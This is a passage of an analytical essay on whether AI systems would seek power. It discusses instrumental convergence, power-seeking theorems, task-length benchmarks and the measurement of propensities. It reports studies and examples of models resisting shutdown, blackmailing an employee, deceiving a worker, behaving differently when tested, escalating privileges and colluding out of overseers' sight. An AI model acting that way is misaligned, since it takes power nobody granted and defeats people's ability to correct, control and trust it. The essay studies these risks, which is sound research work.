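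In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun blamed recent incidents in which AI agents went rogue on badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that are supposed to contain the agents. He said the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". His explanation may be a fair criticism of the companies, but it doesn't answer people who worry about instrumental convergence, who fear that a system will do what someone asked by means that nobody wanted.

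### Fetching the coffee

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* collects the comments in which researchers argued about the 2019 essay after LeCun shared it online. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

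Suppose a delivered coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch the robot off on the way. The robot's expected value is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. A robot that cares only about delivering the coffee will therefore press the button, even though the expected gain is only 0.01.

Zador questioned whether pressing the button would be the best plan, since people might retaliate. He has a point, because if pressing it brings a 5% chance that somebody stops the robot, the robot's expected reward is only 0.95, and it does better to leave the person alone. Russell replied that pressing was optimal in the problem as he had defined it. His example shows that an ordinary goal can give a system a reason to protect itself, but not how often that reason will outweigh others. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put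 a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that he is also trying to avoid robots that nobody can switch off.

LeCun's main replies were about design. He argued that the robot has no further reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. He also said that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, or leave themselves no way to add more. He compared Russell's warning to a warning that cars without brakes would kill people. If something still went wrong, he thought a specialised machine could neutralise the rogue one.

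LeCun cited Facebook, his employer at the time, as an example of correction because it had stopped maximising clicks. Russell took the same example as proof that a company can put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. Both were right about Facebook, but its software did nothing to defend its old objective, and a strategic planner might. Carlsmith, following Bostrom, lists five things that help with many goals: survival, keeping one's objectives unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. A system that recognised the value of keeping its objectives unchanged would have a reason to interfere with the corrections LeCun relies on.

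LeCun directly addressed how much power a system would seek when he said that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate one another. Orangutans are poor evidence for this, because they can't work out what they might gain from controlling the forest. People can make such calculations, and their instrumental goals can be strong. For example, few people value a salary for its own sake, but many work for decades to earn one.

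Pinker has a separate reply to stories in which a machine takes an instruction too literally, for example by flooding a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. He says these stories require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people mean. He counts balancing conflicting goals and interpreting a speaker's intentions as part of intelligence. But here he neglects his own distinction between intelligence and motivation. A con artist can understand his victim's wishes without wanting to fulfil them. Carlsmith expects capable systems to understand what people want, and thinks the difficulty is getting them to pursue it.

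### The billion-dollar cheque

Carlsmith expects a system that plans strategically toward problematic objectives to seek power by default when power would help achieve them. He presents this as an empirical generalisation that could have exceptions.

People plan all day, and most of them seek very little power, but Carlsmith argues that this depends on their circumstances. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, but they don't try to start a billion-dollar company because the likely return is too small for the effort. People also have roughly the same abilities as their peers, and they face laws, social pressure and their own consciences. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a system would do if it could get a lot of power with little effort and had none of these constraints.

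He also considers the objection that humans seek power only because of how they evolved. Some versions miss the argument, which is that power is useful for reaching objectives, no matter whose they are. But he takes seriously the version that developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately try to produce agents that avoid seeking power. They might succeed in training planners that never consider seizing power, like the electrical grid system described earlier.

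Something like this may already happen in people. Carlsmith credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with observing that people rarely consider murder when they make plans, perhaps because their upbringing has taught them not to. Carlsmith doubts the comparison is very reassuring. Murder is a terrible way for most people to get what they want, so they lose nothing by never considering it. He expects people to consider it much more often when it consistently serves their aims, as it might for a sociopath in a lawless place. If he is right, an AI's habit of ignoring power might last only while power isn't very useful to it.

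These examples answer the crude form of the doubt. A system without a drive to dominate isn't necessarily safe, because it could still seek power in order to fetch coffee, make a profit or cure cancer. How likely this is remains an open question. Bengio, who moderated the exchange with Russell, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem of misaligned goals, while Russell would not. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the AI researcher Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that none of the participants realised they should be debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that a system will learn to seek it.

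### Counting end states

In 2021 Turner and several colleagues, including Rohin Shah, published a theorem that is supposed to show that optimal agents tend to seek power. Thorstad (2026) explains the theorem in detail before criticising it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

A small example shows most of the idea. A robot can let someone switch it off, or it can stay on and go to the kitchen, the garden or the workshop. Each of these four end states is permanent. If we randomly assign the rewards 10, 6, 3 and 1, one to each end state, there are 24 equally likely assignments.

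| Where the 10 lands | Number of deals | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 6 | Be switched off |
| Kitchen | 6 | Stay on |
| Garden | 6 | Stay on |
| Workshop | 6 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in 18 of the 24 deals, or three-quarters of them. With 99 places to go instead of three, it would be best in 99% of deals.

The theorem extends this to more complicated maps. Suppose one action leads to a region that contains a copy of everything another action leads to, once we relabel the states, and the robot can reach each region only by taking the action that leads to it. Then whatever rewards we start with, at least as many reshufflings favour the first action as favour the second. This holds however much the robot discounts later rewards.

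Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across the rewards it might have. In the example, a robot that is off gets 5 on average. A robot that stays on can pick the best of three places, so it gets the 10 three times in four and the 6 otherwise, for an average of 9. The robot that stays on therefore has more power in their sense. Learning French would also increase this kind of power, so it is not the same as power over people.

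Turner and colleagues infer from results of this kind that optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

Its main omission is training. Developers choose tasks, penalise behaviour they dislike and test the trained system, rather than assigning rewards at random. If a robot reliably earned the 10 in training by letting people switch it off, we could infer nothing about it from the figure of three in four. Training could also make robots more likely to avoid being switched off, because a robot that developers reward only for work in the garden always has a reason to stay on. The result is also about agents that choose optimally, but a trained system may follow habits that aren't optimal for any reward. So we can't treat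 three in four as an estimate for real systems, or even as an upper or lower limit.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's criticism begins with the statement of instrumental convergence itself. He thinks people combine claims that need separate support:

1. Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
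2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom's original wording asserts the first claim and infers the second from it. Thorstad objects to this inference because agents have more than one goal. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The third claim is stronger still. Many people, like Thorstad, hope their employer will keep paying them, but far fewer would rob a bank for money, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. Svarc makes a similar point with the example of a father who needs some power to look after his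 children but not ever more of it.

The example of the billion-dollar cheque doesn't close this gap, because picking up the cheque hurts nobody. Someone might cross the street for a billion dollars and still refuse to steal it from a bank. Whether an AI system would refuse depends on how much weight it gives to the harm.

Defenders usually respond that misaligned systems would give too little weight to the wrong of disempowering people. Thorstad calls this the argument from misalignment. It holds that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, which would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree. He replies that "misaligned" covers too much. A system that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument requires one of two much worse faults. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the system gives far too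 little weight to the wrong of disempowering people. In *rapid swamping*, it can gain so much of something else it values that the gain outweighs that wrong.

Some invented numbers illustrate how these faults work. Suppose a system gets 80 units of value if it behaves. If it tries to take over, it gets the amount in the table if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, minus a penalty for the harm in either case.

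| System | Value of a successful takeover | Penalty for trying | Chance of success that makes it worth trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest goal, with scruples | 100 | 30 | Never worth it |
| Underweighting: modest goal, no scruples | 100 | 0 | Above 80% |
| Swamping: open-ended goal, with scruples | 10,000 | 30 | Above 1.1% |

The system with no scruples behaves well while its chance of success is 50%, but not if that chance rises to 90%, even though its goals haven't changed. More capability can therefore turn a harmless preference into a dangerous one, so a system's good behaviour while it is weak is limited evidence of what it would do later. But the first system is safe at any level of ability, so defenders have to explain why training would produce the other two.

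### Asking GPT-4o

Thorstad considers three reasons why an AI system might have a bad goal. Developers may reward the wrong thing. One simulated gardener lost marks for every dry tomato it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. A system may also learn a goal that fits its training but not new situations. One agent that learnt to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Finally, people may fail to detect a bad goal, partly because the system could have a reason to hide it.

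He accepts that all of this can happen to some extent, but doubts that it would scale up to catastrophe. One of his reasons is that modern language models understand instructions and morality far better than the simple agents in these examples did. To illustrate, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. It proposed sensible strategies, so he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, an example he took from Russell. It refused, and replied that its aim would be to save lives and relieve suffering.

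This is fair evidence against one old picture of AI, in which a machine takes any badly worded request literally. It provides much less evidence about how a system behaves under optimisation pressure, meaning when training or a search for plans strongly favours whatever gets the best result. The gardener, for example, put the bucket on its head because doing so raised its score. Thorstad described the atrocity to GPT-4o and asked for its opinion, so GPT-4o wasn't doing cancer research and didn't have to find a harmful plan. It also had nothing to gain from one. It gave a decent answer, as training had rewarded it for doing.

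Thorstad's own argument about detection weakens his evidence further. He writes that a system that wished to disempower humanity would hardly tell us. Such a system would also refuse to spread tumours, in much the same words as GPT-4o did. I don't think GPT-4o was hiding anything, but the exchange couldn't show that it was, even if it were. Experiments that let a model act and give it something to gain from misbehaving are a better test.

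He also asked GPT-4o about the keys, and it answered that hoarding them would be a mistake because the game rewards opening chests. But the agent in the experiment had learned to seek keys for their own sake. It hadn't misread the rules, so explaining them would not have helped.

His other reply is stronger. He says that bizarre goals are less likely to survive as developers train systems in more varied environments, and that no known case of a misplaced goal comes close to what a catastrophe would require. Many of the cases involve very simple agents. The agents in the incidents that Forlini asked LeCun about were not simple, but a break-in at a company is still far less severe than the disempowerment of humanity.

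### Three objections to the theorem

Thorstad argues that the theorem doesn't fill the gap. He first objects that Turner and colleagues address the wrong premise. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. This objection is a little too quick, because the theorem doesn't assume that the agent has any such plan, and Russell's robot resists shutdown only so that it can fetch coffee. An agent that resists for ordinary reasons is already seeking some power against people's wishes. However, Thorstad is right that someone still has to show why protecting its off switch would lead an agent to take control of everything else.

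Thorstad next objects to the way the theorem counts states. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the outside world has three, the highest reward will be in Dreamland ten times out of thirteen. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would now go there voluntarily, and developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A defender will reply that a sophisticated agent would see no real difference between counting one sheep and counting another. Thorstad sympathises, but points out that this reply abandons the method of counting states, on which the conclusion about shutdown depended.

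The Dreamland example seriously weakens the counting argument but barely affects Russell's. A robot that wants to deliver coffee has no reason to enter Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has, because there is no coffee there. An argument that a system will resist shutdown has to be based on what the system wants.

Thorstad's remaining objection also shows that reshuffling an agent's values on paper is evidence about its behaviour only if something in its history could have reshuffled them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he values the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Someone could swap these numbers, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out to be a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list gives many more reshufflings that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

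Thorstad is right about this, but he goes too far when he adds that a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral learning or training data to conclude reliably that it should shut itself down rather than disempower humanity. A system could reach that conclusion without acting on it, as Häggström's paperclip machine illustrates. Thorstad discusses only the original theorem in detail, although he expects many of his objections to apply to its successors. One successor, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, is specifically about trained agents.

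### How much power, and for what?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow also tries to find out what follows from very few assumptions about an agent's desires. Thorstad reports Gallow's finding that a superintelligent agent may tend to favour choices that keep its options open. But disempowering humanity might close options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with, and tending to keep options available is different from tending to make them as secure as possible. Gallow concludes that we can't show that AI systems will seek power in any problematic sense without more substantial assumptions about what they are like and what motivates them.

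This limits what anyone can infer from the bare idea of an intelligent agent. It doesn't make power-seeking unlikely, because real systems won't have randomly chosen desires, and the missing assumptions could favour either side. Commercial pressure might produce the ambitious aims Karnofsky fears, while training on human writing and judgements might produce something closer to Thorstad's scruples.

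Thorstad also holds Carlsmith's argument to a stronger claim than it requires. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a claim about what a wide range of agents would be likely to do. Carlsmith needs only some deployed systems to seek power in harmful ways, and he counts their combined effect, so no single system has to aim at disempowering humanity. Very few people have tried to conquer a continent, but those few did great harm to their neighbours. However, a few systems can do this much harm only if others don't stop them, and conquerors have usually met resistance.

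The remaining doubt is therefore about how much power a trained system would seek, how often, and how much harm it would do to people in the process. The answer will differ from one system to another. More power would nearly always help a system that a developer has trained to make as much money as possible, but it would help less often if the system were trained to book dental appointments.

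## Does the doubt about persistent agency survive?

Some sceptics expect most AI to handle a request and then stop, as a system that books dental appointments does once the patient has a slot. A takeover would presumably take weeks or months of preparation, and a system that stops as soon as it has answered can't do that preparation.

### Services in place of an agent

Drexler (2019) gives the most developed version of this doubt in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argues that AI is developing into what he calls *comprehensive AI services*, a collection of services that each do a limited task with limited resources and time. The collection could do anything a general intelligence could, because one of its services is to develop new services, but no system in it would have to be an agent with plans of its own.

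His main example is translation. An ideal translator would know a great deal about psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, and might be superintelligent. But each job would begin with a source text and end with its translation. If developers optimised the system for speed as well as quality, they would remove any tendency to think about anything other than the translation.

Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to support this. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, a superintelligence can have the goal of translating one sentence. Gathering resources would only delay the translation. He therefore limits instrumental convergence to goals of indefinite scope and duration, and thinks that nearly all practical tasks are bounded or could be. He counts asking users what they want, monitoring a service and upgrading it among these tasks.

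This is a good objection to any version of instrumental convergence that covers all goals. But a short task mainly removes the reason to prepare for the long term, and other reasons to seek power can remain. Russell's coffee robot only has to fetch coffee, yet it still gains by disabling the person who might switch it off.

Drexler also separates learning from use. A person learns from her own experience and keeps what she learns, but the developer of a self-driving car can pool the experience of a whole fleet, train a new version centrally and send out copies that learn nothing on the road. People could also put a question to several different AI systems and have others criticise the answers. He suggests using fixed copies with no memory of earlier questions, which would make a shared deception hard to sustain.

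He says there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people will probably build unsafe agents unless someone prevents it, because so many want to. One of his examples is a system with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that a share price will fall and then crash a power grid. But he claims that services could do all the useful work, so nobody has a compelling practical reason to build a self-modifying agent with open-ended goals.

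Carlsmith notes that many of these arguments are about self-improving or unbounded agents. An APS system need not be either, since it might plan only when someone gives it a task. So the two men can agree that nobody needs an agent with open-ended goals and still disagree about whether bounded planners are dangerous.

### Looking only a short way ahead

Developers might also build what Carlsmith calls *myopic* systems, whose objectives reach only a short way into the future. Such a system has less reason to deceive people or gather resources if the benefits come later. He thinks it would also be more likely to give up power after using it.

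Suppose a system earns 1 point for each day of ordinary work. It could instead spend 10 days gathering resources, earn nothing during that time, and then earn 2 points a day.

| Days the system cares about | Days needed to gather resources | Points from ordinary work | Points from gathering resources first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 7 | 2 | 7 | 10 |

With a horizon of 7 days, the system does its ordinary work. With a horizon of 30 days, it does better by gathering resources first. In the last row the horizon is 7 days again, but the system is now more capable and can gather the same resources in 2 days, so it has a reason to gather them. This is why Carlsmith warns that a horizon short enough to be safe may not stay safe as the system becomes more capable.

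He thinks myopia might well help, but sees two problems with relying on it. First, people will want to automate the pursuit of long-term objectives, such as running factories and managing scientific experiments. Second, a system does well on a task with many steps only if its early steps prepare for the later ones, so he expects reinforcement learning on such tasks to produce systems that look further ahead. On the other hand, myopia is a fairly coarse property, and developers may find it easier to produce and check for than most other properties.

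A sceptic can reply that short-lived parts could together carry out long projects. Carlsmith's automated chief executive, for example, has separate systems for writing, judging and dividing up plans. None of them needs to run for more than a minute or remember the last plan. The surrounding software keeps sending them new work toward the company's aim, so the aim lasts and the planning continues after each system stops.

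People designed this arrangement, but Carlsmith says modular systems might also interact in unexpected ways and begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Drexler agrees that this possibility needs more study.

They differ more over whether people will stay in charge of such arrangements. Drexler accepts that a battlefield system may have to react faster than any officer can. But he thinks strategy depends more on quality than on speed, and that a system able to make an excellent decision could also offer people excellent options. This is plausible for a decision that a board makes once a year, but less reassuring for the thousands of smaller decisions the board never sees. Carlsmith adds that a person in the loop may make no difference. If a manager approves every plan without reading it, a machine could replace her without changing how the company behaves.

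### Three kinds of persistence

"Persistence" can mean at least three things in this dispute, and the locksmith could have any of them without the others:

- Long work: she spends all day on one difficult safe.
- Memory: she keeps a notebook, so on each visit she knows what she found on the last one.
- An unassigned aim: through years of ordinary jobs she hopes to get into the bank vault one day, although no customer ever asked her to.

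Patience and a notebook would help her rob the bank, but many honest locksmiths have both.

### How long a task can an AI system finish?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from the testing organisation METR, proposed the best-known measure of how well AI does long tasks, the *50% time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR records how long skilled professionals take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each task. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs, and the 50% time horizon is the time at which that predicted chance is 50%.

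The figures below for the first four models come from METR (2026). METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
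| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | At least 16 hours | None given |

The top of this range is very uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. It also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after publishing the first four figures. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 has fallen from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary summary.

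Few newer values are available. As of early September 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was still the latest addition to METR's chart. METR reported figures for GPT-5.6 Sol separately in June, but did not consider them robust.

The name "time horizon" can also mislead. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person needs, so a horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 16 hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on messier work, so a model with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily do every job that takes a person 16 hours. Results are uneven even within the suite. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

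The measure is still some evidence about persistence, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, both of which a system also needs to return to a plan after a lapse.

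The intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are far apart, so measurement error can't explain the growth from minutes to hours. The picture of AI as something that answers one question and stops is a few years out of date.

### What carries over to the next session?

METR's tests provide little evidence about memory between sessions, because each attempt is independent of the others. A language model on its own normally keeps nothing from one session to the next. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while people use it.

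Developers add memory with ordinary software. They run the model inside an agent framework, or *scaffold*, a program that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. METR uses several scaffolds, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A scaffold can also save the model's notes in a file and add them to its input later, so the system can keep a lot of information even if the model itself keeps none. By late 2026 this technique was familiar in chat assistants and coding agents.

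Developers have a commercial reason to improve this. METR compares an agent on its tasks to a new employee or freelancer, who lacks the background that an experienced colleague has. Customers will often prefer an agent that has that background.

Drexler lists ways for developers to control what a system retains, such as restarting it from an earlier saved state. These still work, but someone has to choose to use them, and they make the system less useful as a colleague. Carlsmith adds that if a system remembers events and learns while it works, the abilities it develops could be hard to predict. A person who learns to hack into bank accounts becomes more likely to consider plans that involve hacking. Similarly, a system with three months of notes about a company's network may have options that nobody tested for when its notes were empty.

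Separate copies can share information too. Drexler thought collusion would be hardest among many different systems that couldn't observe most of one another's actions. But a company often runs many copies of one model. In July 2026, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board while attacking the company Hugging Face.

### An aim that nobody assigned

A system could have a long time horizon and an excellent memory and still pursue only what people ask of it. METR sets every task in its suite, so we can't learn from its results whether a model still has any aim after a task ends.

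Taking away memory wouldn't rule out an unassigned aim either. Bengio and colleagues, who proposed the Scientist AI, hold that goals need a persistent state, but a model's weights could provide one. If training leaves a tendency toward some outcome in the weights, every copy starts with that tendency, even if it knows nothing about what earlier copies did. Memory would matter for carrying out a plan. If a plan took 40 hours and each session lasted 8, copies that shared notes could finish it in five sessions, but copies without notes would start over each time.

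Some evidence suggests that training can create lasting aims that nobody assigned. Carlsmith describes, at second hand, an experiment by Ackley and Littman with simulated creatures that could hide from predators in trees. Over many generations, the creatures evolved such a strong attraction to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave. Similarly, human evolution selected for people who passed on their genes, but they evolved other desires, and many now use contraception.

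These examples support the claim that selecting for good performance can produce an aim other than performing well, and that this aim may last after it stops being useful. We can't infer from them how often this happens in language models, which are trained very differently. Hägele and colleagues got scattered answers when they asked Claude Sonnet 4 about disconnection. This is evidence against a lasting aim of that kind, but it comes from one model and one question.

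Better evidence of persistent agency would be the same unassigned aim appearing in unrelated tasks, in sessions that share no notes, and under instructions that give the system no reason to pursue it. An agent that breaks rules for many hours to finish its assigned task might still be very dangerous, but it would not meet this standard, because its persistence could come entirely from the task.

There is therefore now much less reason to doubt that AI systems can work on long tasks and retain memory, capabilities that developers can improve and sell. The doubt that these systems have aims nobody assigned them has weakened much less, because the ability to work for longer is not evidence of such aims.

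But a system may not need a final aim of its own to be dangerous. Its owners could give it a job that lasts for years, such as increasing a company's profits, and the memory to do it. It would then have a lasting aim and plenty of time to pursue it. The remaining question would be whether it would take power its owners never meant it to have.

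## Can a propensity be measured, and who has to show it?

The obvious way to test whether a system would take power that nobody gave it is to offer it the chance and watch what it does. Developers already test for dangerous capabilities in a similar way, but propensities are harder to test.

A model that completes a task once has shown that it can do it, unless it succeeded by luck. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have lacked the right tools or not made a full effort. Testers therefore put a lot of work into *elicitation*, the search for prompts, tools and extra training that bring out the best a model can do.

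Her propensity to steal is the share of opportunities to steal that she would act on. It changes with the value of what is in the house, whether anyone is watching and how far behind she is on her rent. If she takes nothing on one visit, that is weak evidence that she is honest. A single theft would show that her propensity is above zero, but not how high it is.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that a system can also have a propensity without the matching capability. For example, it might keep trying to prevent its own shutdown without knowing which commands would work.

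### A thousand clean runs

Suppose a developer runs a model 1,000 times in situations where it could misbehave, and it never does. If the true rate of misbehaviour is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>1000</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>1000</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

If the rate of bad runs were above about 0.3%, the developer would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one. The test therefore supports the claim that the rate is below about 0.3%. But if customers then use the model a million times, a rate of 0.3% means 3,000 bad events.

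| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the rate | Bad events this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 1 |

The upper bound on the rate of misbehavior is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs. The true rate could be lower, even zero. But a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of completing a 1,000-run test without misbehaving.

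All of this assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of how people will use the model, and they rarely are. Testers often repeat a few scenarios many times, so a thousand runs may provide much less information than one run in each of a thousand different situations. Customers will also give the model tools, documents and conflicting instructions that no tester thought of.

A model that can recognise tests makes this worse. Suppose such a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs it treats as real and never in those it treats as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of runs, a tenth of the rate in actual use. If it recognises every test, they will see none, however many runs they do.

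The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes growing experimental evidence that models can distinguish testing from deployment. In one of the best-known studies, researchers showed models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance, and the researchers concluded that models often know when someone is evaluating them. Summerfield and colleagues doubt this conclusion because sorting other conversations is different from knowing one's own situation. For example, a network can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

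They are right about the word "know", but this matters less for measurement. If a feature common in tests and rare in ordinary use changes what a model does, the rate in tests will differ from the rate in ordinary use, whether or not the model is aware of its situation.

### Ordinary work on a computer

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tried to measure how often models seek power when nobody tells them to. They put seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in charge of a simulated Linux computer. Each model worked through ten maintenance tasks in one continuous session, with up to 25 turns per task, and wrote down its reasoning beside each command.

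Azarm and colleagues counted behavior as power-seeking if a model tried to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task required. For example, a model that has to create an account for reading log files might also give itself full control of the machine.

The instructions came in four versions. One was neutral, one warned the model that it would face termination if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, one told it that someone would review its work for shortcuts, and one included both the warning and the notice of review. Each model did ten sessions with each version, for a total of 7 × 4 × 10 × 10 = 2,800 tasks.

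Another AI model read the logs and flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of the total. The corrected rates for individual models ranged from zero for Grok-4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no other model exceeded 1.6%. Some of Gemini's total probably comes from confusion, because it could see the names of later tasks and sometimes started on them before anyone assigned them.

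The threat of termination didn't have the effect we would expect from a survival instinct. Before the human corrections, the judge flagged 1% of tasks (7) in the version with only the threat and 2% (14) in the neutral version, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat by going back to tasks it had failed in order to raise its score, and it openly wrote that it was doing this.

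These results are good evidence that the models don't grab power at every opportunity. They are harder to turn into one number for a model's propensity, because the rate varied widely with task length. The models sought power in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, but in only 1.0% of tasks that took five turns or fewer. A customer with nine short tasks for every long one could expect a rate of about 1.8%, compared with 4.9% for a customer with equal numbers of each.

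The number also depends on which behavior counts as evidence of the propensity. During some sessions, Azarm and colleagues sent the model a security alert, with the correct code, telling it to abandon its task. Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts and GPT-5.2 rejected about 40%. GPT-5.2's replies requested signed credentials. Opus's replies described the alert as an attempt to trick the model, because it arrived as a user message. The researchers had no way to send Claude models a system message in the middle of a conversation.

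Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals separately, as resistance to goal modification. If they had counted them as resistance to termination, the rate of power-seeking would have been many times higher. The motive behind such a refusal can be hard to identify, just as a locksmith who hangs up on a caller claiming to be the police may be evading the law or protecting her customers.

Even the cleanest result, Grok-4 Fast's zero confirmed cases of power-seeking in 400 tasks, supports only a modest claim. If the tasks were independent, the upper bound would be about 0.75% of tasks. But they came in 40 sessions, each with the same ten tasks in the same order. If only the sessions are independent, the upper bound is about 7% of sessions. Grok-4 Fast also tended to give up on hard tasks after four or five turns. This may partly explain its good record, in which case a more persistent successor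 might not match it.

The study has other weaknesses. To check that the judge could detect power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and ignore termination signals, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. Such blatant power-seeking is easy to detect, so this result doesn't show that the judge would catch subtler cases. The human reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had cleared, and assumed that the rest were harmless too.

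Azarm and colleagues built a realistic environment to make the tests harder to recognise, and searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they had recognised them anyway. This search could have missed a model that recognised the test without writing about it. They also note that a plan to gain power may need more than 25 turns to develop. The power-seeking they found was minor, far from the catastrophic degree that Thorstad distinguishes from ordinary power-seeking.

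### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, by Lynch and colleagues, put 16 models under much more pressure by placing them in fictional crises. In the best-known one, a model works as an assistant with an objective set by its company. It reads in the company's emails that an employee who might get in its way is having an affair. Some models used this to blackmail the employee.

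In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note that harmful action was the only option in the scenario that would preserve the model's goal, so the experiment may have tested problem-solving more than self-preservation. Some models also justified their actions by the company's interests, not their own survival. But Lynch and colleagues said that the artificial setting could have led them to underestimate how common such behaviour would be in real use.

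A test like this can show that a model's training has not ruled out blackmail and what sort of pressure leads to it, but not how often the model would blackmail anyone in a real company, because nobody knows how often a real company would put it in such a position. *SysAdmin* is closer to the ordinary case, but it provides little evidence about how a model would act in a crisis. Deciding whether to trust a model requires both kinds of evidence, since a model that behaves well in ordinary work may still misbehave under extreme pressure.

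### Lessons from apes

Summerfield and eleven co-authors, all at the UK AI Security Institute, think researchers have read far too much into staged behaviour. They compare research on AI *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Those attempts seemed to go well at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learnt 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. But the researchers had mostly collected impressive anecdotes. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Much of the rest looked like random signing that continued until food arrived.

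Summerfield and colleagues find the same faults in studies of scheming, including reliance on anecdotes. In a famous story from 2023, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

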